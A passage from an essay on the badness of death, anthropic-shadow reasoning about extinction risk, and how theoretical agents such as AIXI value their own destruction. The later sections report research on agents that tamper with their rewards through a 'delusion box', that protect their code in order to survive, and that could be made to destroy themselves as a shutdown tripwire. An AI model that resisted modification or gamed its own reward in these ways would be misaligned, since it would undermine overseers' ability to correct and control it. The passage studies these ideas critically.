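Epicureans can insist that whatever is bad for us must make us worse off at some particular time. This principle is convincing for toothache, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion when applied to a life that is too short. The problem with such a life is that there is not enough of it, which isn't a condition anybody is in at a particular time. Sušnik (2020) suggests that Epicureans could concede that death can be good or bad for a person's life while denying that it is good or bad for the person, but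 leaves open whether someone who says this is still an Epicurean. Even with this distinction, we can still compare the total value of a shorter life with that of a longer one, and most people do care how their lives go.

### The time before birth

Lucretius's best-known argument looks in the other direction. When Carthage was at war with Rome and the whole world shook, he says, we felt nothing, because we did not yet exist. He calls the ages before our birth a mirror of the time after our death, and asks what is so terrible about what we see in it. As an argument:

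1. It was not bad for us that we did not exist before we were born.
2. Not existing after death is no different in any way that matters.
3. So it is not bad for us either.

The deprivation account can accept that non-existence is not a horrible state to be in. But Lucretius's comparison also raises a problem for the account, which Feldman (2011) describes in *Brueckner and Fischer On the Evil of Death*: if early death deprives us of the goods of a longer life, late birth seems to do so too, yet nobody is troubled by having been born late.

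Nagel replied that nobody could have been born much earlier. A child born a century before you would have been someone else, whereas you would still have been you if you had died later. Fischer's counterexample is a fertilised egg that spends years in a freezer. Someone could have thawed it sooner, and the same person would apparently have been born earlier. Nagel himself was never happy with his reply. In a footnote he credits Robert Nozick with a story in which people grow from spores that existed long before their birth, so each could have hatched thousands of years earlier. Nagel thought they might regret the missed years, but not in the way that people mind dying.

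Frederik Kaufman has tried to defend the reply by changing what counts as the same person. If your memories and character are what matter to you, then someone who began from your egg in another century would not be you in the sense you care about, while living longer only adds to the person you already are. Cyr is sceptical, because a bad education can be a misfortune for a child even if a good one would have produced an adult with different memories and a different character.

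Fischer and Anthony Brueckner instead imagine a hospital patient testing a drug that gives an hour of intense pleasure followed by amnesia. She wakes up not knowing whether she had the hour yesterday or will have it tomorrow, and she hopes for tomorrow. We care about future pleasures and are fairly indifferent to past ones, so death takes away something we care about and late birth doesn't. Lucretius could accept this as psychology but call the preference irrational. In later papers, Fischer and Brueckner maintain that it is rational. One reason to agree is that people have plans they can carry out only in the future.

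Feldman prefers to keep the symmetry and start thinking of late birth as bad. This is less odd than it sounds, because if you were going to die tomorrow, you might well prefer to have a thousand glorious years behind you instead of fifty. The symmetry argument gives us a reason to treat late birth and early death alike, but it doesn't settle which attitude we should change.

It also matters less when there is something to decide. Nobody chooses when to be born, so whatever you missed before your birth is missing from every option you have now. It can't be a reason to choose one over another, whereas the years ahead can differ from one option to another.

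### Counted as zero, or left out

In the two-button choice, the agent's decision depends on what "nothing" means. If being destroyed is worth zero, RISKY's even chance of 10 points is worth 5, against 6 for SAFE, so the agent presses SAFE. It doesn't need to fear destruction or attach a penalty to it, because destruction already leaves it without points it could have had.

Feldman's kind of comparison gives the same margin. Relative to SAFE, RISKY gains 4 points half the time and loses 6 the other half, which comes to 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 6 = −1. A designer who accepts the deprivation account should therefore not also set d at −6, because that would count the same missing points twice and make RISKY worth 2. Rubio, in *Death's Shadow Lightened*, takes the Epicurean position to be that the harm of death is either mundane or non-existent. A few forgone points would be a mundane harm, and they are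 enough to make SAFE the better choice.

The zero is the total number of points the agent has received when the run ends, so it does not require a destroyed agent to have a welfare level of zero afterwards. If the agent had already earned 100 points, destruction would leave it with 100, and the choice would be between an average of 105 and a certain 106.

The agent would be indifferent between the buttons only if it refused to make the comparison. Frugé, in *Epicureanism and Skepticism about Practical Reason*, describes an Epicurean who does something like this. Frugé argues that Epicureans need more than the claim that a subject can be harmed only while it exists, because one reading of the deprivation account is consistent with that claim. The most plausible Epicurean view is the stronger one that no merely possible state of affairs can be good or bad relative to the subject who dies. The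 points a destroyed agent would have earned are merely possible, so on this view they would not count against its destruction.

This position is consistent, but it has a serious drawback. Suppose there is a third button, EXIT, which destroys the agent for certain. With d at zero, SAFE scores 6 points more than EXIT. But an agent that refuses the comparison has no reason to prefer SAFE even to EXIT, and the woman who swallowed the poison has no reason to take the antidote for her own sake. Epicurus told people to weigh the pleasures and pains that follow from a choice, so he is very unlikely to have wanted this result.

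Refusing the comparison also doesn't give RISKY a value of 10. That figure comes from conditioning on survival, which leaves EXIT's value undefined because there are no outcomes left to average. Calculating this way requires a reason to discard the outcomes in which the agent is destroyed, and the claim that being dead is not bad doesn't provide one.

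## Survivorship bias and the record of past catastrophes

Epicurus's arguments don't determine p, the chance of surviving a press of RISKY. If an agent has pressed such buttons before, its record can't include a fatal press, which makes it hard to estimate p from that record. Statisticians call a milder form of this problem *survivorship bias*, which means treating those who survived a hazard as typical of all who faced it.

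### Wald's bombers

The best-known example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular story, American commanders saw that bombers returned with many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they planned to armour the fuselage. The mathematician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines, because the planes hit there had not come back.

Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, compared this story with the sources and found little evidence for its best parts. Wald did study aircraft damage for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, but his eight memoranda are very technical and contain no advice to the military. Five estimate a plane's chance of surviving once it has been hit, and only one deals with the vulnerability of different parts. Casselman softened his verdict in a postscript, after the statistician Stephen Stigler pointed him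 to a note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits. Wald assumed, on good evidence, that hits in combat fell evenly over the plane, and so inferred that the parts with few holes were the vulnerable ones. The reasoning in the story therefore seems to be Wald's, though nobody has documented the scene with the commanders.

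The memoranda also contain a method for working out what happened to planes that nobody could inspect. In one example, 400 planes set out and 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Wald assumed that enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes. If a plane has the same chance q of surviving each hit, then

0.080/q + 0.050/q² + 0.010/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20.

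Each term is the share of planes that returned with a given number of hits, scaled up to the share that would have done so if hits were harmless. These shares must add up to the 20% of planes that took at least one hit. The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down, and about 12 of the 20 missing planes went down at the first hit.

This works because Wald knew that 400 planes had taken off. Someone who knew only about the 380 that returned could not have written the equation. Humanity seems to be in a worse position when it studies disasters that could have wiped it out, because it knows of only one case, its own, and could not be studying that case if it had died out.

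### When the observers are the survivors

Geologists use craters, ash and similar traces to estimate how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that such estimates are too low for events that could have prevented humans from existing. The title refers to past catastrophes that nobody could discover because they would have left no observers. The argument relies on an *observation selection effect*, a bias in the evidence that arises because someone had to exist to collect it.

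Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in some past period, such as an enormous volcanic eruption. It happens with probability P. If it happens, the line leading to present-day humans survives with probability Q, and if it doesn't happen, the line survives for certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the eruption took place, given that humans exist now, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, then out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and life leading to observers continues on 50 of these. Observers therefore exist on 550 planets, of which 50, or 1 in 11, had an eruption. The real chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

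In general, the ratio between the two figures is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches 0. With P still at 0.5 and Q at 0.01, the ratio is 50.5. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly have killed everyone. Ćirković had presented the same model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), where he remarks that we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow but can't expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday.

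The effect should be strongest where an estimate relies on the Earth's own record. Estimates of the risk from supernovae and black holes are less affected, because astronomers can watch supernovae in other galaxies and can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole from what they know about the Sun's neighbourhood. For asteroids, Ćirković and colleagues offer a chart of known craters by size and age as a possible illustration of the effect, since it shows no very large recent craters. The chart is weak support, because impacts of that size are so rare that the last few million years would probably contain none even without survivorship bias.

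Ćirković and his co-authors apply the argument most forcefully to physics experiments. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at much higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without causing a disaster. One disaster they considered was vacuum decay, in which empty space would drop into a lower energy state and the change would spread outwards, destroying everything it reached. Nobody would survive it, so Q is 0 and the ratio is infinite. Ćirković and his co-authors say that the Hut–Rees argument should therefore not reassure us, and they find the same error in a safety report on the Large Hadron Collider. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, has a topic entry on *anthropic shadow* that presents the bias as an established effect.

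### Bounds meant to avoid the bias

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already tried to find evidence that did not depend on the Earth's survival. They thought that survival alone could not rule out that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every 10,000 years and that ours has been extremely lucky. So they looked at other planets. None from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, and we would still be here to notice if one had. This check does not work for vacuum decay, which spreads at the speed of light, so nobody would see it destroy another planet before it reached them.

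To estimate how often vacuum decay could happen, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were frequent, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region is still intact at time t if the average time between catastrophes is τ. The chance that an observer's planet formed as late as the Earth is less than 5% if τ is below 2.5 billion years, and less than 0.1% if τ is below 1.1 billion. They concluded that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

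The physicist Adrian Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that the formation date gives no information about most hazards. Once a planet exists, a constant risk gives it the same chance of lasting another few billion years whether it formed early or late. The factor e^(−t/τ) is right only for a hazard that also acts before the planet forms, and an asteroid can't destroy a planet before it forms. This objection seems correct, but vacuum decay could prevent a planet from forming, so the method may still work for vacuum decay, the hazard for which it was most needed.

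Kent also questioned the conclusion that colliders pose a yearly risk of at most one in a trillion. That figure depends on the assumption that natural collisions are at least a thousand times as likely to cause a disaster as experiments are, but on more cautious assumptions the factor is only ten. He disagreed that one in a trillion is reassuringly small when the loss would include everyone alive and all future generations.

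A simpler method estimates extinction risk from how long humans have survived, then checks how much selection could have distorted the estimate. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which gives a species a chance of e^(−μt) of lasting t years. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be about one in ten at a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, and about one in a million at a rate of 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the natural rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Using the two million years of the whole genus *Homo* lowers the probable bound to 1 in 870,000. These bounds cover only natural hazards that have not become worse, so they don't apply to nuclear weapons.

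The selection effect arises if language, writing and science take a long time to develop. Anyone able to date fossils would then find a long past behind them, however dangerous that past had been. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tried several models of how long this development takes. If observers can appear by chance at any time, the bounds hardly change, staying within a factor of two even if observers would take billions of years to appear on average.

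A 200,000-year record of survival remains good evidence that extinction is rare, because where extinction comes quickly, the few species that produce observers must have produced them quickly. Suppose extinction comes after 1,000 years on average and observers after a million. The species that produce observers before going extinct will typically do so after about 1,000 years, so their scientists will find a short record.

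The distortion is serious only if observers almost never appear early in a species' history. In the extreme case, a species needs exactly 200,000 years to produce observers, so all observers find that their species has survived at least that long, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Parts of Africa have evidence of artwork and advanced tools from as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If the timing could vary that much between human communities, it probably wasn't fixed for the species.

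They also look at species whose survival was less necessary for observers to exist today. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. The Toba eruption in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, was the most severe of the last two million years, and some researchers think it nearly wiped out humanity. Yet most other great apes show no population collapse at that time, which makes it less likely that humans survived only through extreme luck.

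This selection effect does not require the observer to be conscious or even alive. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors note that a machine estimating a hazard would also have to allow for it if the machine's ability to make the estimate was correlated with the hazard.

### Why survival counts as evidence

A more radical answer is that no correction was needed. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether we could easily have had different evidence.

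One of his examples adapts a common story about selection effects. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes, and she catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch tells her little about whether the pond has small fish. But suppose Sarah knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in this pond. The big holes are now strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. She couldn't have caught a small fish in either version, so that alone doesn't explain why she learns so little about them in the first.

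In another example, David seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat Mediterranean food, and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the food, because he could have found ten such people even if it was bad for the heart. Suppose instead that he randomly picked ten young people who ate Mediterranean food, and all ten lived to 100. It is still trivially true that no living centenarian has died of a heart attack, but these ten could have died before reaching 100, so their survival is good evidence for the diet.

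Someone who collects reports from whichever agents survived RISKY is like David in the first version. It is less obvious which version fits humanity. Nobody picked out the Earth four billion years ago to see whether it would survive, and nobody searched the galaxy for a surviving planet. Thomas doesn't think the analogies can settle this, so he turns to a model.

In the model, called Supervolcano, one person lives in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack is the nth person, for some large n. He knows Q but not P. The geological record shows that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations and that life survived them all. Jack wonders whether P is close to f or much higher.

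Thomas argues that P is probably close to f because two effects cancel out. Jack's existence is evidence that eruptions are rare. But given that life survived, there were probably fewer eruptions than usual, so the number he finds suggests a true rate above f. Someone who considers only the second effect will conclude that Jack should correct his estimate upwards.

To illustrate, suppose there are a million dangerous planets, where P is 1/2, and a million calm ones, where P is 1/11. Q is 0.1 on all of them, and eleven generations of possible eruptions go by.

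| | Dangerous planets (P = 1/2) | Calm planets (P = 1/11) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Life survives | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Life survives and the record shows exactly one eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |

About 39% of the dangerous planets where life survives have a record of one eruption in eleven, compared with about 10% of the calm ones. If we took survival for granted, this record would therefore favor the dangerous planets by a factor of about 4. But survival was about 280 times as likely on the calm planets. About 99% of all observers who find one eruption in eleven live where that is the true rate, so they are right to take their record at face value.

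The calm planets come out ahead by a factor of 72. Someone who tossed a coin eleven times and got one head would prefer a coin with a 1/11 chance of heads to a fair coin by exactly the same factor. For any P, the probability that there are k eruptions in n generations and that life survives them all is

[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k.

Everything before the last factor is the ordinary formula for coin tosses. The last factor, Q^k, is the chance that none of the k eruptions was fatal, and it does not depend on P. Multiplying the likelihood of every hypothesis about P by the same number does not change the result of Bayes' rule, so once Jack has counted the eruptions, he learns nothing more about how often they happen from having survived them.

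The longer model in *Anthropic Shadow*, which covers a series of disasters, uses the same formula with one factor for frequency and another for deadliness. In its example, two of four possible disasters took place. If every frequency is equally probable beforehand, the most probable frequency afterwards is 2/4, as it would be for a coin that landed heads in two of four tosses, and nothing like the 5.5 appears in the model.

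The 5.5 answers a different question, one that assumes P is already known. If Jack knew that P was 1/2, he should expect to find eruptions before only about 1/11 of the generations. But finding eruptions before 1/11 of them doesn't mean he should conclude that P is 1/2. Thomas compares this to a familiar mistake about medical tests, which is to ignore how likely the patient was to be ill before the test. A negative result is strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but a patient who was almost certainly ill beforehand may still be more likely to be ill than healthy. Jack would make the same mistake by ignoring the evidence from survival, which had already made a high P very unlikely.

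If Q is 0, every eruption is fatal, and Jack can be sure without digging that there haven't been any, so the geological record adds nothing to what he already knew. But he already knew that life had lasted for n generations, and that is strong evidence that P is close to 0. Thomas compares this evidence to seeing a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row.

A frequency of zero will still probably underestimate P, since P can't be below zero. If every value of P was equally probable at the start, the estimate after 1,000 generations without a catastrophe would be 1/1002. The same is true of the coin, so the underestimate has nothing to do with anyone's existence being at stake. If Thomas is right, Hut and Rees were entitled to count the Earth's survival as evidence that colliders are safe, though Kent's other worries would remain.

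### The Martian's view

A sceptic might reply that Jack, unlike someone tossing a coin, could never have seen the bad outcome. Thomas answers by moving from the coin case to Jack's in small steps.

In the first step, Jacob tosses a coin and counts the heads. His dog, Gemma, barks with a known probability each time she sees heads, and today she doesn't bark at all. Her silence is evidence that there weren't many heads. But once Jacob has counted them, he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence. Toby Crisford had earlier made much the same argument in a forum post, *against anthropic shadow*, using the colour of the sky as his example.

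In the next step, Jill lives on Mars, where everyone is safe, and studies the Earth. Eruptions replace heads, and fatal eruptions replace barking. Jill could have found a dead planet, but she finds one where life has lasted n generations and an eruption preceded a fraction f of them. She has no reason to treat this case differently from the coin case, so she should conclude that P is close to f.

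Jack could not have found a dead planet, but he and Jill can know the same things about the Earth's history. Each can also know that both of them exist and that he or she is one of the two. The only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". This could be evidence about P only if it was more probable on some values of P than on others. Whatever P is, there are just two people he might be, and Thomas sees no reason why P should affect which. So Jack should agree with Jill about P.

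The Martian makes it easier to see what is wrong with saying "I could not have observed otherwise". If Jack exists, the record he finds must be free of fatal eruptions, but it was not certain that the Earth would have an nth generation. Jill can see that any of the earlier generations might have been the last and that none was. Jack knows this too, and it is no less informative just because he wouldn't have been around to learn the opposite.

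Thomas finds the same omission in the two sets of bounds. The correction that Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested assumes that humans lasted long enough to become observers, and counts only what the length of the record adds to that. When Thomas includes lasting that long as part of the evidence, the time observers need to develop drops out of the calculation, just as Q did, and the original bounds stand. This holds even if observers need exactly 200,000 years. For Tegmark and Bostrom's problem, he uses the fact that vacuum decay hasn't reached us in 13.7 billion years. At the 5% level, this gives a τ of at least 4.5 billion years, compared with their 2.5 billion. Neither change makes much practical difference, since both papers had already found the risks to be very small.

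### What Thomas assumes about who one is

The step from Jacob to Jill needs more defence than the others. Gemma's barking doesn't affect how many people ever live, but a fatal eruption does, because it prevents all later generations. This difference matters on some views about *self-locating belief*, which is belief about who and when one is.

Imagine someone who knows all about two possible worlds but doesn't know which person he is. One world contains 10 people and the other contains 100, and both include Jacob. If he learns that he is Jacob, the odds of the smaller world relative to the larger one rise tenfold, because he had a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in the smaller world and only a 1 in 100 chance in the larger. Now suppose that a coin toss decides which world is real. He can give heads its known chance before he learns who he is or after, but not both.

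Thomas thinks that someone in an ordinary situation, who knows who they are and has not yet seen the coin land, should give heads its known chance. Otherwise, we couldn't reason about a coin without first asking how the toss might affect the world's future population. He finds it strange to ask what someone with no idea who they are should believe, and he is happy to accept whatever the answer turns out to be.

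This assumption is appealing, but Thomas expects it to be controversial. Some philosophers avoid the conflict by also treating "I exist" as evidence. It is more probable in worlds with more people, which can exactly offset the shift in probability towards worlds with fewer people.

A small example suggests how much the choice matters. Suppose life on a planet lasts at most two years, with one observer in each year. The risk of extinction at the end of the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal prior probability. An observer finds herself in the second year. Life had a 1/2 chance of surviving to that point if the risk was high and a 9/10 chance if it was low, so by ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the probability that the risk was high is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%.

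Suppose she rejects Thomas's assumption and instead thinks of herself as picked at random from everyone who ever lives in her world. If there is only one planet, she gets the same answer, because in a world that survives she has a 1/2 chance of being the second observer whichever risk is correct, so this factor cancels.

The answer changes if there are a vast number of planets, all with the same risk. Second-year observers make up 1/3 of all observers if the risk is high (0.5 out of 1.5) and 9/19 if it is low (0.9 out of 1.9). The probability that the risk is high is then about 41%. Survival is still evidence of safety, though weaker than Thomas would take it to be.

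She would learn nothing and stay at 50% only if she thought of herself as picked at random from second-year observers alone, as if someone had settled in advance that she would be one of them. With enough planets, there will be some such observers on either hypothesis. She would then be in the same position as the people David found when they were already 100. This reasoning is coherent, but it is hard to see why anyone should start from that assumption, and the original papers on the anthropic shadow don't argue for it.

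### An agent's own record

If Thomas is right, an agent that has survived RISKY many times can treat its survival as evidence that p is high, even though it would find the same record whether p was high or low, provided it was still there to look. Suppose the agent initially thinks p is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.5, and then survives ten presses. The chance of surviving all ten is about 90% if p is 0.99 and about 0.1% if p is 0.5, so the agent should now be over 99.8% confident that p is 0.99. An engineer who had followed this one agent from the start would reach the same conclusion.

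The inference depends on everything the agent knows. If it learns that a thousand agents started and that it is the only one left after ten presses, it knows how many were lost, as Wald did, and it should conclude that p is about 0.5. Its own record is the same as before, but it now has the 999 losses as evidence too. A record of survival is also weak evidence about a button that works differently from the ones the agent has pressed, just as 200,000 years without extinction are weak evidence about nuclear war.

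Updating on survival in this way is different from conditioning on survival when choosing. In the original two-button choice, the agent already knows that p is exactly 1/2, so it can't learn anything more about p from its record, and SAFE is still the better button however many presses it has survived. Whether surviving a quantum gamble should make someone believe in many-worlds is a separate question, because on that interpretation there is always a branch in which they survive.

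## How the theoretical agent AIXI values its own end

The anvil problem is clearest for an agent that always expects another percept, but AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1. If Martin and colleagues are right to interpret this shortfall, called measure loss, as a probability of death, AIXI can represent its own end. It also assigns that end a value, although nobody chose the value and it does not appear in AIXI's equation.

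### Programs that stop

Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses output percepts for a while and then nothing more, because they halt or get stuck in a calculation that never finishes. Wyeth and Hutter explain that AIXI has to keep these programs because no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will go on producing output.

Suppose three programs remain after some history, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the agent is considering pressing a button. The program with weight 1/2 predicts a green light. One of the others predicts a red light, and the last never outputs anything again. AIXI then gives green a probability of 1/2 and red a probability of 1/4. These sum to 3/4, so the measure loss is 1/4. In general, for an environment ν, a history h and an action a, the measure loss is

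L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e given h, a),

where the sum covers every possible percept e. Mathematicians call a set of probabilities that can fall short in this way a semimeasure.

A program that uses random numbers can have a measure loss of its own. In the two-button choice, pressing RISKY produces a percept worth 10 points with probability 1/2 and otherwise produces no percept, so the measure loss is 1/2. Martin and colleagues point out that every sequence of death probabilities has a semimeasure that matches it, including sequences in which the danger grows with the agent's age or begins only after the agent opens a certain door.

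### What normalisation deletes

Normalisation divides each probability by the total:

ν_norm(e given h, a) = ν(e given h, a) / Σ ν(e′ given h, a).

In the example with the lights, normalising raises the probability of green to 2/3 and red to 1/3, and the program that stopped no longer affects the prediction. For RISKY, the 10-point outcome had probability 1/2 out of a total of 1/2, so its probability becomes 1 and the agent values RISKY at 10 points. Normalising therefore conditions on survival, one step at a time. The EXIT button destroys the agent for certain, which leaves no probability to rescale, so the formula divides zero by zero.

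*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) identified a different problem in Hutter's original definition of AIXI with an unlimited lifetime. The definition averaged the total reward over histories of length m and then let m grow without limit. A history that ends at step 5 is missing from every average in which m is greater than 5, so the rewards the agent received in it are not counted. In the paper's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, the first action has a value of zero, so the agent chooses the second.

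Leike and Hutter describe this formula as conditioning on surviving forever. But it doesn't rescale the probabilities of the histories that survive, so it errs in the opposite direction from normalisation, making the agent too reluctant to die. Their replacement, which Martin and colleagues also use, counts each reward when it arrives:

value = Σ γ(k) × (expected reward at step k).

Here γ(k) is the weight given to step k, and the expected reward at that step is the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by the probability that the agent survives to receive it. An agent that dies keeps the reward it has already earned and gets no more.

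### A death state worth zero

A model can also represent death as a state that the agent never leaves and in which it receives the same percept at every step, whatever it does. Someone then has to decide what reward that percept includes.

Martin and colleagues prove that a death state with reward 0 is equivalent to a measure loss. They take any environment with a measure loss and add a new "death percept" with reward 0. They assign it exactly the missing probability, leave all other probabilities unchanged, and make the percept repeat for ever once it occurs. The probabilities then sum to 1 at every step, and every policy has the same value as before, because the value is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities and the new histories add only zeros to it.

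RISKY has an expected value of 5 whether death is represented as measure loss (1/2 × 10) or as a death state worth 0 (1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0). An agent that uses a semimeasure therefore behaves as if d, the value of destruction, were 0, which is also the score Epicurus's "nothing" would get if it were treated as a score.

Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. This is true as long as the measure loss occurs where the agent would actually die. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, and doesn't show that the programs AIXI favours will stop when an anvil hits its computer. That depends on which programs are shortest, and the commenters on Bensinger's dialogue could not settle that question.

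### Moving the zero

To study the effect of the implicit zero, Martin and colleagues begin with AIμ, an agent that knows its environment from the start. AIXI, by contrast, has to estimate its probability of death, and the estimate changes with experience. They also assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0, because otherwise the agent would have nothing to decide.

If no reward is negative, AIμ never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately, because such an action is worth 0 and some other action is worth more. If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes a fatal action whenever one is available, because 0 is better than any negative total. Death is the worst possible outcome under the usual rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and the best if rewards lie between −1 and 0.

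This is surprising because subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, just as switching from kelvin to Celsius doesn't change which of two days is warmer. The table shows the effect of lowering every reward by 11 points in the two-button choice with EXIT added.

| | SAFE | RISKY | EXIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, death worth 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
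| Every reward 11 lower, death still worth 0 | −5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Every reward 11 lower, death state also 11 lower | −5 | −6 | −11 |

In the middle row, RISKY gives −1 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 0 = −0.5. An agent with only SAFE and RISKY now presses RISKY, although the buttons work as before. If it also has EXIT, it presses that. In the last row, the reward for an explicit death state drops with the others, to −11. RISKY is then worth 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × (−11) = −6. SAFE is again better by one point, so the agent presses it.

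The difference arises because the change subtracts 11 points only if the agent is alive to receive a reward. SAFE always leads to a reward, so its value falls by 11. RISKY leads to a reward half the time, so its value falls by 5.5. In a longer run, subtracting c from every reward lowers a policy's value by c times the number of steps the agent can expect to survive, with later steps counting for less. If the agent survives forever under every policy, all the values fall by the same amount. Otherwise, the value falls least for the policies that get the agent killed soonest.

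Subtracting points can change the agent's choice even if the rewards stay positive. With 3 points off, SAFE gives 3 and RISKY gives an even chance of 7, which is worth 3.5, so the agent presses RISKY. The guarantee for non-negative rewards covers only certain death, and AIμ will still risk dying if the expected reward is high enough. Adding points can make the agent more cautious. If RISKY gives an even chance of 14, it is worth 7 and beats SAFE, which gives 6. With 10 points added to both rewards, SAFE is worth 16 and RISKY only 12.

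Valuing death at zero is therefore not neutral. A designer who chooses a scale for the rewards also decides, perhaps without noticing, how bad death is compared with everything else. For example, a designer might subtract one point per step to make a robot hurry. If the robot's model treats destruction as the end of its percepts, this penalty also gives it a reason to end the run by breaking itself. An explicit death state would prevent this, but then someone has to choose d, and the theorem doesn't determine its value.

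Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts an AI system down when it shows signs of dangerous ability. Existing tripwire proposals need an explicit condition that the system must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way round it. An agent with negative rewards would need no such condition, because it would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is dangerous in its own right, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be difficult. I also think the moment of destruction would depend on how well people had protected the hardware, which has little to do with how dangerous the agent was. An agent that could easily break itself would do no useful work, while a well-protected one might become very capable as it searched for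 a way to destroy itself.

### Agents whose code can change

Under measure loss, death is the end of the agent's percepts. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) instead treats death as a change to the agent's program. A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), considered agents that can modify themselves in environments that can read their code. Ring and Orseau also let the environment write to the code. The agent dies if its program turns into one that no longer pursues its goal, even if percepts keep arriving and the new program responds to them.

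Ring and Orseau also give the agent a "delusion box", which lets it alter its observations, including its rewards, before it receives them. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so an agent that maximizes reward will set the box to show 1 at every step. It will do this even if it isn't certain the box exists, provided it thinks that is likely enough. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, it will start using the box, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence. For r = 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

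Once the box is set, the agent's reward can't get any higher, and the main threat to that reward is losing the program that keeps the box set. Ring and Orseau compare this agent with a survival agent, which scores 1 at every step while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that the optimal versions of the two agents behave identically in a simplified case where the only program that can replace the original is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output zero. The agent still receives true information about the world alongside its fake reward, so it can watch for threats.

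This is a strong result for an agent that nobody rewarded for surviving, though Ring and Orseau present it as an argument about a special case, not a general theorem. It also depends on the score of 0, because the agent protects its code to keep scoring 1 while the code is intact instead of 0 afterwards. If the highest reward the box could show were also 0, the agent would lose nothing by letting the simpleton replace it.

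Caring only about survival can also make an agent too cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless.

Ring and Orseau prefer an agent that seeks knowledge. This agent also needs to protect its code in order to learn, but it gains nothing from survival alone. It has no use for the delusion box, because observations it has written itself teach it little about the world. They conclude that this design may suit general artificial intelligence best. Their argument shows that such an agent would pursue its intended goal, but not that the goal would be safe for others.

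### The shortfall as ignorance

The mathematics doesn't require the missing probability to represent death. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a chance of dying. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note announcing the paper, Wyeth says he doesn't think anyone has sufficiently justified the death interpretation. A program may stop because it has no more predictions to make, not because it predicts the agent's death.

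Their alternative is to treat the shortfall as ignorance. In the example with the lights, green has a probability of at least 1/2 and red of at least 1/4, and the agent doesn't know where the other 1/4 belongs. If those are the only two possible percepts, the probability of green could be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. A *credal set* is the set of all complete probability distributions that fit what the agent knows.

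Each action now has a range of expected values, so the agent needs a rule for choosing between ranges. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule, which judges each action by the lowest value in its range. A formula called the Choquet integral gives this lowest value. If rewards can range from 0 to 10, RISKY is worth between 5 and 10, so a pessimistic agent values it at 5.

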